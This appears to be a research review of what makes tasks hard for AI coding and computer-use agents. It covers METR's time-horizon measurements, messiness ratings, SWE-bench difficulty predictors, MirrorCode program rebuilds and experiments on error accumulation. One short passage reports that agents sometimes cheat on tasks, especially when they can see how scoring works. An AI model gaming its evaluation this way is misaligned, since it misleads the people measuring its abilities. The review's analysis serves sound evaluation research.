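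Because the score gives every item equal weight, it can't show which features matter. Two tasks with a score of 4 may have no item in common. Kwa and colleagues provide some evidence on this by sorting failed runs by cause after reading them. They read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 repeated an action that wasn't working in 12 of its failures, while o1 did so in only 2. But o1 abandoned the task too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. This category included runs in which the agent submitted a solution without checking it, often before looking at all the relevant information.

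The instructions for one task pointed agents to a local file that documented a programming interface. Agents usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. In another task, they had to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified the encoding.

These failures suggest that hidden state and weak checkability make tasks harder for agents. In both examples the agents could easily have found the missing information, so they failed because of a bad habit, not because the task was impossible. However, o1 solved more tasks than GPT-4, so its remaining failures came from harder ones. With so few runs, the change in the causes of failure could reflect the tasks as much as the models.

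Kwa and colleagues found that AI agents improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks between 2023 and 2025, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the study's most useful result for predicting which capabilities will arrive last. If the pattern holds, messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, and it delays a month-long project by no more than it delays an hour-long task.

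The finding is encouraging for forecasters, but it is based on about two years of data and a few models, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference in pace. Success rates also cannot exceed 100%, so once agents complete nearly all the clean tasks, their results on messy tasks can catch up in percentage points even if the horizon on messy tasks is growing more slowly.

The larger problem is that the suite leaves out tasks that are hard to check, even though weak checkability is the main suspected cause of slower progress. A program scores every task, so the item for scoring that isn't purely automatic has the same value throughout. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph* (2026), Nathan Witkin used METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones to argue that many of the tasks are extremely unrealistic. For example, few of them require the agent to use a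 limited resource efficiently. Kwa and colleagues accept part of this criticism, saying that their results do not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that would have to be automated to replace a software engineer.

### A null result on 25 factors

In 2026, a researcher with access to METR's task data tested individual task properties on newer models. The researcher placed GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, inside each HCAST and RE-Bench task with the same tools an agent would have, and asked it to rate the task on about 25 factors, nearly all of them yes-or-no. The researcher left out the very short tasks because recent models almost always succeed on them.

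Many of the factors concerned feedback, such as whether the agent could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether it could at least check a reasonable substitute, and whether it got informative error messages. Others concerned novelty. GPT-5.4 judged whether a task resembled those in a model's training, whether known approaches were enough to solve it, and whether it needed an idea that was not already on the internet or in the materials provided. Some factors concerned structure, such as whether the task split into short pieces or whether one expert could hand it over to another halfway through. A few factors combined several others, including one that encoded Greenblatt's claim about easily checked software tasks.

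The researcher compared these ratings with each task's residual difficulty, averaged over OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The researcher measured the relationship by ordinary correlation, by the difference in average residual difficulty between tasks with and without the factor, and by how well the factor predicted whether a task would be easier or harder than expected. Before running the full analysis, the researcher named the three factors that seemed most promising and a wider set that seemed worth testing.

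Almost no factor showed a clear effect. The three factors thought most likely to matter had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was in the opposite direction to the one expected. In the wider set, only "only known approaches" reached significance in the expected direction, and it did so barely, on one of the three measures. This factor applied if the agent could solve the task by combining methods it already knew, including roughly how to carry them out. Correcting for the number of factors tested makes significance hard to reach, but few factors would have passed even without the correction.

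A rough calculation shows that this result is compatible with the messiness study, where a simple score explained a quarter of the remaining variation. Explaining a quarter of the variation corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. If 16 unrelated items contributed equally to the score, each would have a correlation of 0.5 / √16, or about 0.13. Removing 66 very short tasks from METR's enlarged suite of 228 would leave about 160. With 160 independent tasks, a single factor needs a correlation of about 0.13 to reach the usual 5% threshold in the expected direction, and about 0.23 after correction for 25 tests. The real thresholds are higher because METR's tasks come in families of similar tasks. Modest effects could therefore add up to a sizeable penalty without any one of them being detectable. A single factor with a correlation of 0.5 should have shown up clearly if GPT-5.4 had rated it accurately.

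The researcher offers several explanations for the null result and still believes that agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than others. The best of these explanations is probably that the differences are larger outside METR's suite, which consists of automatically graded tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has speculated that agents do better on MirrorCode, another set of coding tasks, because it provides precise specifications that agents can check their work against, or because companies already train on similar work. A comparison within a single suite would miss much of any such difference. But this can't fully explain the null result, because the researcher thinks that large differences also exist within METR's suite.

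The ratings may also be poor. GPT-5.4 did not see model solutions, which makes it hard to judge how much new thinking a task needs, and it could only guess whether a task resembled something in another company's training data. The limited number of ratings the researcher checked seemed reasonable, but some definitions were vague, and a yes-or-no answer is a crude measure of something like novelty. Such errors pull correlations towards zero. If half the variation in a rating is noise, a true correlation of 0.3 will appear as about 0.21, below the corrected threshold.

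Errors in residual difficulty would have the same effect. When METR's estimate of the human time is wrong, so is the predicted success rate. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in its enlarged suite that were longer than eight hours. If an estimate is half the true time, an agent near its horizon will appear to do about 15 percentage points worse than expected, which is a bigger error than the effect of one messiness point. Some tasks also depend on websites that have changed since people attempted the tasks.

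Cheating may also distort the results. METR gives an agent a score of zero if it cheats, even on a task it could have solved honestly. Agents may find it easier to cheat when they can see how the scoring works. If so, the zero scores would make tasks with good feedback look harder than they are and hide some of the benefit of checkability.

The choice of curve is a less likely explanation, because the researcher tried a different way of calculating the residuals and it made no meaningful difference. The four models were already very good at most of the suite, which seems a more important problem, though the researcher does not list it. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. When the curve predicts a success rate of 90%, an agent can exceed the prediction by at most 10 points, so nearly all the information comes from a small number of failures.

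The last explanation is that several factors matter and interact in complicated ways. The researcher moved moderately toward this view and now thinks agents' strengths are hard to describe using simple, objective properties of tasks. The calculation above supports this view, although noisy ratings would produce the same result. After reading many transcripts, the researcher's best guess is that agents do well on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can raise a score in small steps without throwing away a partly working solution. Both patterns would fit with models being weak at finding new approaches. The statistical test doesn't confirm this guess.

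The study also provides no evidence about the pace of progress. All four models were from about the same generation, so the data can't distinguish a factor that slows improvement from one that imposes a fixed penalty.

### Horizons in other domains

Task features vary much more across different kinds of work than within METR's suite. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and various estimates of how long the tasks take people. It fitted the usual curve, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

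| Domain | Horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time | Does length predict difficulty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Mostly yes, but weakly for the best models on science questions |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Unknown, because METR had to assume a slope |
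| Tesla's self-driving system | Measured by a different method | About 20 months | Unknown, because METR assumed a constant failure rate |
| Questions about videos | None estimated, though models answered most questions on hour-long videos | None estimated | Hardly at all |

Computer use is the clearest example of a domain where horizons are much shorter but grow at a similar rate. A 50-fold difference is between five and six doublings, which matches the lag of about two years that METR reported, since horizons were doubling about every four months at the time. The cause may have little to do with the six features. The paper introducing OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. Agents often planned the right steps but clicked in the wrong place. Poor clicking may not explain the similarly short horizons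 on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read the underlying structure of a web page as text.

Self-driving improved far more slowly than anything else in the comparison. Driving depends on timing and its mistakes have severe consequences, but the slow improvement is only weak evidence that these features slow progress. METR counted an hour without human intervention as success on an hour-long task, and took its Tesla figures from a website that combines surveys with data from tracking apps. Drivers may turn the system on only where they expect it to work. METR also thinks that Waymo, a rival that doesn't publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead of Tesla. And a driving system is a different kind of product from a language-model agent, with different hardware limits and developers.

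METR's treatment of videos shows where the time-horizon approach stops working. With METR's typical slope of 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. METR dropped a benchmark from the main analysis if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25, at which a doubling multiplies the odds by less than 1.28. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6, it would succeed on about 92% of four-minute tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.25, it would succeed on 73% and 27%. Its horizon would still be one hour, but we could infer little from that about what it can do.

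On one video benchmark, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR extrapolated that the model's success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. Length might have mattered so little because long videos contain a lot of irrelevant footage. To test this, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from another benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to watch. The length of the relevant footage also made little or no difference. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps than one about a short video. This fits the theory of accumulating errors, in which length matters only where it adds steps that can go wrong. However, people can skip through a video, so its running time may be a poor guide to how long the question takes them.

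The exclusion rule is sensible for estimating horizons, but it has a drawback for predicting which tasks AI agents will master last. If the difficulty of a kind of work depends mainly on hidden state or judgment, length will predict it badly, and the rule will remove that work from the comparison. The remaining benchmarks are there partly because length matters in them. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Other features may therefore explain more of the difficulty outside software.

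Progress can also appear faster on one benchmark than on another because of how researchers estimate human times. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from public software projects, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's suite for models of the same period. But the SWE-bench times were estimates for engineers who already knew the code, and they were especially low for the easiest problems compared with the times of METR's contractors. This made the weaker models' horizons look too short and the later growth too fast.

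Similar doubts apply to the comparison across domains. Only some of the benchmarks had good measurements of how long the tasks take humans. For competitive programming, Thomas Kwa relied on how long such problems had taken him while preparing for job interviews. In a comment on the Transformer article, Witkin objects that the benchmarks share METR's problems, including guessed human times and unrealistic tasks, and that AI companies train heavily for all of them. Witkin therefore thinks the agreement between the benchmarks adds little support.

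That is a fair objection to treating the nine benchmarks as independent confirmation of rapid growth. It does less to undermine the finding that levels differ by 40 to 100 times, since errors in human times are unlikely to produce a gap that large. METR acknowledges that it does not know whether performance on real tasks trails benchmark performance by a constant factor or improves more slowly. The comparison also included very few domains with short horizons, so it can't show whether domains that start far behind usually catch up.

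### How reliable the measurements are

All these studies use human time as their baseline, so they depend on how well it tracks difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. They estimated each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve, called a spline, to the relationship between human time and difficulty.

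The spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian tested their predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. The new method did better than the best version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they tried, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

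This matters for studies of residual difficulty. METR's curve predicts that a 30-minute task will be much harder than a two-minute one. If the two are about equally hard, the longer task will seem easier than predicted and the shorter one harder. Since messier tasks tend to be longer, this error could hide part of the messiness penalty. The messiness study, which included models from the GPT-4 period, is more vulnerable to the error than the study with the null result, which used only strong models.

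Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores, which do not depend on converting difficulty into minutes, almost exactly match METR's published horizons after rescaling. This match gives METR's trend some unexpected support. METR's chart may be a good measure of general ability on these tasks even where its values in minutes are misleading.

The human times are a separate source of error. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, errors in them hardly affected the doubling time but changed the horizons much more. If METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, or just over four months of progress at the current pace. An error of this size in only one class of tasks could easily hide the effect of one or two messiness points, or be mistaken for it, but it could not explain the gap between coding and computer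 use.

Some critics think the trend is partly an artefact. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes its S-shaped curve, almost any model that solves one more task will appear to continue the exponential trend. A reply below the post points out that many other curves produce the same trend. Nguyen and Fithian add that the fitting doesn't use models' release dates, so the pattern over time comes from the data. These replies answer the charge that METR's method builds in the growth, but they don't address the shortage of long tasks.

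Critics worried about that shortage from the start. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a 2025 critique, one of METR's researchers said that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. The shortage left the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The larger suite of 2026 reduced the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But in March 2026 METR reported that its results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents solved more of the suite. Correcting one mistake in the fitting procedure had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Kinniment and colleagues have since moved to harder tasks.

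The choice of success rate can also change the apparent pace of progress. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* looks for the task length at which a model's success curve crosses that of METR's human participants. This crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Part of the difference arises because human success falls more gently with task length than agent success does. If the human curve is half as steep, every doubling of an agent's 50% horizon moves the crossing point by two doublings. The crossing point is a reasonable way to estimate when agents will be more reliable than METR's contractors at a given task length, but its faster growth doesn't mean that agents' underlying ability is growing three or four times faster than METR thought.

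Forecasts for the last tasks to arrive are especially sensitive to the shape of the trend. According to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four plausible trends fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. The choice of trend makes little difference for a class of tasks three doublings behind. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, the class lags by 10.8 months. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the lag is just under 10 months. For a class ten doublings behind, the lag is 36 months on the steady trend and about 23 on the accelerating one.

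## Studies of coding tasks: what separates solved from unsolved ones

METR's suite has a few hundred tasks, too few to detect modest effects of single features. Public software projects can supply tens of thousands. Their developers describe bugs in reports called issues, keep a record of every change to the code, and maintain automatic tests. A researcher can take the code as it stood before a bug was fixed, give an agent the issue, and run the tests on the agent's code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass on the developers' fixed code, so they show whether the agent fixed the bug. The rest check that the agent broke nothing else. Researchers can also measure the developers' own fixes and compare them across tasks.

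SWE-bench, which a Princeton group published in 2024, collected 2,294 such problems. SWE-bench Verified, a version with 500 human-checked problems, became the standard test of coding agents. According to Digital Applied (2026), the best model had solved 95% of them by June 2026. The remaining 25 or so are too few to show much about what makes coding hard, so studies of difficulty need larger collections or results from weaker agents that still fail often.

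### Scattered fixes and large codebases

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) uses a public record of about 258,000 agent runs on 51,000 tasks. Every run used the same agent, the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B in a scaffold that allowed up to 100 steps. Excluding tasks that could not be processed left 45,769 from 1,553 mostly Python projects, with an average of 4.8 runs per task. The agent solved 50% of these tasks every time, 32% never, and only 18% in some runs but not others. As in METR's data, the outcome depended much more on the task than on chance.

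The researchers described each task with 54 features, all calculated by fixed rules. They trained a statistical model on 80% of the tasks and used it to predict which of the remaining tasks the agent would solve at least once. The table gives the model's accuracy as an AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen solved task above a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

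| Features used | Examples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Known fix (13) | Lines deleted; number of separate blocks edited; distance between blocks | 0.846 |
| Codebase (14) | Number of files; number of top-level folders; depth of folders | 0.839 |
| Wording of the request (27) | Length; pronouns per sentence; chains of "and" | 0.599 |
| Known fix and codebase (27) | | 0.861 |
| All 54 | | 0.863 |

The three most influential features were the number of lines the fix deleted, the number of separate blocks it edited, and the average distance between those blocks. The number of top-level folders in the project came next. Higher values of each pushed the prediction towards failure.

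The score for the codebase features is probably too high. The sample has about 29 tasks per project, and Al-Haque and Johnson split the tasks at random, so their model was usually tested on projects it had also trained on. It could have learned that the agent does badly in a certain project and identified that project by its file count. Anything that makes a project hard, such as an obscure subject or faulty tests, would then have looked like an effect of size. Testing the model on entirely new projects would show how accurate it is without this advantage.

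Clear instructions may still matter, because the wording features measure only grammar. Al-Haque and Johnson acknowledge that these features capture the conditions for ambiguity, not whether a reader would be misled. "Saving fails on some machines" is a simple sentence with no ambiguous pronouns, but it leaves out nearly everything an engineer would want to know.

Wording seemed to matter more for tasks of medium difficulty. At least one wording feature was among the five strongest influences on the prediction for 70% of these tasks, compared with 27% of the easiest and 7% of the hardest. Perhaps the agent gets small fixes right even when they are poorly described, and fails at large ones however good the description is. But half of the features concern wording, so some would reach the top five by chance wherever the fix and the codebase have little influence.

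### Scattered fixes and hidden state

An issue usually describes a symptom in one place. If the repair needs edits in six places, the agent has to find the other locations itself, which makes them a form of hidden state. One of the two strongest interactions Al-Haque and Johnson found was between the number of edited blocks and the number of top-level folders, which makes sense if searching is the hard part.

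Scattered fixes would be harder even if the agent knew every location. An agent that gets each edit right 90% of the time will complete a six-edit repair only 53% of the time. Scattered repairs also tend to take people longer, and the dataset has no human times, so we can't tell from it whether these repairs are harder for agents than the time they take people would predict. The 100-step limit may also have lowered the agent's success rate by stopping it in large projects before it had finished searching.

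*EviRepair* (2026), a study of agents that repair security flaws, offers a little evidence on why large fixes are hard. The EviRepair system uses one team of agents to diagnose the flaw and another to write the repair. It and its rivals all did worse as the known fix got longer, but EviRepair declined less. It succeeded on about 72% of fixes of 21 to 50 lines, compared with about 56% for its rivals, although it had no lead on the few repairs that spanned many files. Replacing the diagnosis team with a single agent lowered overall success from 73% to 69%, and replacing the repair team instead lowered it to 68%. If large fixes were hard only because agents lacked information, replacing the diagnosis team should have hurt much more than replacing the repair team. However, each drop amounts to about ten of 230 tasks, so this evidence is only suggestive.

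Scattered fixes are probably best seen as a mixture of length, accumulating errors and hidden state. The hidden state is mild because all the code is available to read.

Current models still do worse on larger repairs. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Its reference solutions touch 67% more files than those in the previous version, and its codebases are 25% larger. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the old version and 45.5% on the new one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. Cognition also made the grading stricter, so the lower scores can't be attributed to larger scope alone.

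### Predicting which tasks agents will solve

Results from a single agent may reflect that agent's peculiarities. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, combined results from dozens of models on four coding benchmarks. Their method starts from item response theory, which Nguyen and Fithian also used on METR's tasks. For an agent of ability θ attempting a task of difficulty β, the probability of success is

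P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. An advantage of one point raises it to 73%, and two points raise it to 88%.

Ge and colleagues replaced θ with the sum of a model ability and a scaffold ability. Few agents had attempted more than one benchmark, but many models and scaffolds had, so the split let the researchers place all four benchmarks on one scale. Model abilities ranged from −5.0 for GPT-3.5 to 3.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most scaffolds fell within about 1.5 points of zero, which suggests that the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold. However, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, so their scores are rough.

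Adding the two abilities gave an AUC of 0.93 for new pairings of a familiar model and a familiar scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 0.85 for a prediction based only on how often other agents had solved each task.

The researchers used 15 ratings to predict the difficulty of tasks that no agent had tried. Claude Opus 4.6 read the request, the tests and the known fix, then supplied 12 ratings, including how unusual the task was, how hard a solution would be to verify, how precisely the request described the fault, and how complex the fix was. GPT-5.4 explored the code and rated its size, its programming languages and how widely the solution was likely to spread across it. A linear formula turned the ratings into a predicted difficulty, which the researchers entered into the equation above along with the agent's known ability.

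Ge and colleagues also tested adding the sources of information one at a time, choosing the best 15 ratings at each stage. The columns show the AUC on unseen tasks.

| Benchmark | Agent's average success only | Request | + codebase | + tests | + known fix | Difficulty measured from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.833 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder repairs) | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.748 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
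| GSO (making programs faster) | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.728 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.796 | 0.797 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

With all the information, the ratings closed 28% to 56% of the gap between knowing only the agent and knowing the task's measured difficulty. On three benchmarks, more than half of that improvement came from the request alone. The request was much more predictive here than its wording was in the other study, probably because Claude judged the request's content instead of its grammar. A good reader can also guess from a request how much code the repair will involve.

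GSO was the exception. Its tasks name a function to speed up and include a script that measures the speed, but they give no hint of which changes will work. Only adding the known fix as an input improved the predictions much, perhaps because the hard part of an optimisation is finding the idea.

Forecasters can't examine the fix for a task that nobody has solved. This limits Al-Haque and Johnson's study more, because their strongest predictors come from the finished fix, even though they present their method as a way to estimate difficulty before running an agent. In Ge and colleagues' study, removing both the tests and the fix lowers AUC by only 0.003 to 0.061 (see the table above). Their predictions were much weaker when they tested on a benchmark whose results they had not used at all, with an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO.

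It is unclear which individual features made the predictions accurate, because Ge and colleagues report accuracy by source of information and not the weight of each rating. They also didn't adjust for human time. A complex fix in a large codebase usually takes people longer, and they cite research by Liu and colleagues in which difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. The ratings may therefore have succeeded partly because they reflect task length. This may explain why AI ratings were useful here but predicted almost nothing in the test of 25 factors on METR's suite, which did adjust for length.

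The equation also rules out faster progress on some tasks than on others. If a new model's ability is one point higher than an older model's, its odds of success are higher by the same factor on every task, routine or unusual. To find a feature that slows improvement, researchers would have to let that feature's effect differ between older and newer models.

### Rebuilding whole programs

All these repairs are fairly short. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that agents failed nearly all the issues in its sample that needed more than four hours. A year later, agents were completing coding projects that would take a person weeks, provided the specification was exact.

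The evidence comes from MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It gets the program's documentation, some example tests and a working copy of the original, which it can run on any input. Epoch AI describes these materials as a precise specification. The agent has no internet access, but it can check its code against the visible tests without limit. Scoring uses hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of them hidden, and the new program must reproduce the original's output exactly on every one.

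The best-known success is gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilds failed one obscure test out of 2,001, so they did not meet the benchmark's standard.

At least one run passed every test on 17 of the 25 programs, and the best run passed over 99% of the tests on four more, according to the paper's results as quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*. The paper also lists pkl, a configuration language with 61,000 lines of code, as successfully rebuilt. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks and reformats Python code, and also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, an email authentication library.

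Size is part of the explanation. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that all the tested models reliably rebuilt the small programs, while none solved any of the largest. That seems to conflict with the pkl result, unless pkl is not in the largest group or its rebuilt version, like gotree's, was only nearly perfect. Lines of code are also a poor measure of size, since one target program that only selects and reorders the columns of a table is listed at 87,000 lines.

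Hidden state, timing and novelty probably don't separate the solved programs from the unsolved ones, because they vary so little across the programs. The inner workings of every program are hidden, but the agent can test the original freely, and the original's output is always correct. Nothing changes while the agent thinks. The agent must design its own structure for each program, but every target already exists and none requires a new invention.

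A better guess is that the hard programs have unusually many separate behaviours to discover. A code checker applies a long list of rules, each with its own exceptions. A mathematics package can write the same correct answer in several ways, only one of which matches the original. Requiring a program to pass every test magnifies the difficulty. An agent that gets each of 2,000 independent tests right 99.95% of the time will pass all of them only 37% of the time. The Decoder reports that failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Nobody has published a statistical comparison of the solved and unsolved programs, and 25 programs would be too few to support firm conclusions.

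### What MirrorCode implies about length

Claude Opus 4.6, which had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's suite, also rebuilt gotree. The estimated human time for that task, two to 17 working weeks, is roughly 80 to 680 hours, or 7 to 57 times the model's horizon. With a slope of 0.6, METR's curve would give the model a 16% chance of success at 80 hours and 3% at 680. Ord's original model, which assumes a constant failure rate, would give it 1% at 80 hours and practically no chance at 680. A single success could be luck, or the estimate of the human time could be too high, since nobody measured it directly. But agents came close to rebuilding most of the programs, including some larger than gotree, so length can't be the main obstacle on this kind of work.

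Agents sometimes failed to finish long tasks because of a token limit rather than the tasks' length. *MirrorCode*'s preliminary results, announced in April (Rein, 2026) and relayed in Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026), showed that Opus 4.6 had not finished pkl but was still making progress when it reached its token limit. By the summer, Opus 4.7 had rebuilt pkl. On one of the largest tasks, an agent worked alone for 19 days at a cost of $2,600. If errors accumulated at a fixed rate and agents had no way to catch them, giving an agent more time would be of little use.

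The most likely reason for these results is that the agent can find its own mistakes. Every difference between its program and the original is an error it can see, locate and correct. This supports Greenblatt's view that the ability to test one's own work matters more than the length of the task. The results are weaker evidence about long projects in general, because an agent can build 40 commands largely one after another. Epoch AI rightly replies that agents have to devise a structure for the whole program and can't translate it piece by piece, but the visible tests also show when a poor structure has broken something. On a project with no original to compare against, a bad early decision might go unnoticed for weeks.

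Removing the visible tests and the working copy from the same program would show how much they help. Comparing MirrorCode with METR's suite can't show this, because their tasks differ in many other ways, including how closely they resemble the exercises companies train their models on.

### Leaked answers and weak tests

Qwen3-Coder was trained on public code, and the tasks in Al-Haque and Johnson's study come from public projects, so the agent may have solved some of them partly from memory. Such contamination can distort comparisons between tasks as well as raise scores. Famous projects appear more often in training data, and if they also tend to be large, memorization will make large codebases look easier than they are. Codebase size could then hurt performance more in a company's private code than it did in the study.

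MirrorCode has the same weakness, since most of its targets are open-source programs that models may have memorised. Epoch AI checked for signs of this. Agents rebuilt several programs with no signs of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it, so memory was probably not the main cause of success. Agents also rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, which takes more than reproducing the original code. Epoch AI still can't rule out that memory helped.

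Two audits of the original SWE-bench, cited by Al-Haque and Johnson, found that many tasks counted as solved either leaked the solution or had tests too weak to reject a wrong one. Removing these tasks cut success rates by more than half. A leaked solution removes both the hidden state and the novelty from a task, so success on it is no evidence that an agent can handle either.

Tests can also be unfair to agents. Ge and colleagues point out that tests often check for behaviour the request never mentions, so an agent can do everything asked of it and still fail. Some of the 32% of tasks that Qwen3-Coder never solved may be of this kind. Such tasks look like hard coding problems in the data, but the obstacle is hidden state. Even fair tests measure only what a program does, so code can pass them and still be too poorly written for a project's maintainers to accept.

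## Experiments that lengthen tasks or hide their state

In the coding studies, large repairs also tended to be scattered ones in big codebases, so researchers could not tell from the data which of these properties made agents fail. An experiment can separate them by changing one thing about a task. Suppose an agent reliably moves a file into a folder, and a researcher then asks it to move fifty files. If the agent now fails, the subject, tools and wording can't be the cause, because they haven't changed.

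It is hard to lengthen a task without also adding state. An agent moving fifty files, for example, has to keep track of which ones it has already moved. These experiments also measure length in actions, whereas METR measures it in the time a skilled person needs, so the experiments' results don't convert directly into an arrival lag.

### Long chains of easy steps

The cleanest test of task length removes almost every other difficulty. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

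All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But the best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs when it had to answer without reasoning first.

At a constant error rate, a model that gets 99% of steps right would complete a chain of about 69 steps half the time. In this experiment, however, the error rate rose during the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added properly to its own previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the rise was not just old mistakes carried forward.

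To find out whether the cause was the growing amount of text or the mistakes in it, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When the rewritten history contained no errors, the largest models were still almost perfect, so the amount of text mattered little to them. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. Larger models were no less prone to it. A plausible reason is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same vein, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

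### Whether newer models still repeat their errors

On this task, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were as accurate on turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the correct result instead of continuing a pattern of errors. Or they may work out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Limiting models without reasoning to the last few turns also helped, but this works only when a task doesn't depend on anything older.

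Reasoning also lengthened the chains that models could complete in one go. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without reasoning, even very large models could not add more than about six. These models are all from 2025, so today's best can probably handle longer chains.

The evidence from agents that use tools is less reassuring. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that agents built on small models tend to repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Describing the failed call in the record instead of quoting it removed 76% of the effect. Seeing the wrong text itself seems to make repetition more likely, much as seeing wrong totals did in the adding task.

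Training can weaken this habit without eliminating it. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tested two versions of a model at the same 191 points where a tool call had failed. The version trained with reinforcement learning on multi-turn tasks corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the version without that training. Neither result is strong evidence about the most capable current agents.

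### Losing track of a value

Long runs can also go wrong when every step is correct. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning. The model had to number each record, copy its code, add two figures and flag any code that had appeared before. Across 20 runs (8,000 steps), it never misnumbered a record.

The model did get worse at recognising repeated codes. The chance of a first error of this kind rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier were no harder to spot late in the run than early on. The additional errors came from codes that had appeared much further back and from new codes that the model wrongly flagged as repeats, so length caused errors here mainly because there was more to remember.

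Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The numbering failed in all 20 runs, while the copying and adding were not noticeably worse. In another test, Serval secretly added 10 to the count partway through. The model continued from the wrong number in every run, but recovered within two steps if each message included a reminder of the correct one. This differs from self-conditioning because the model still added one correctly and only its starting number was wrong.

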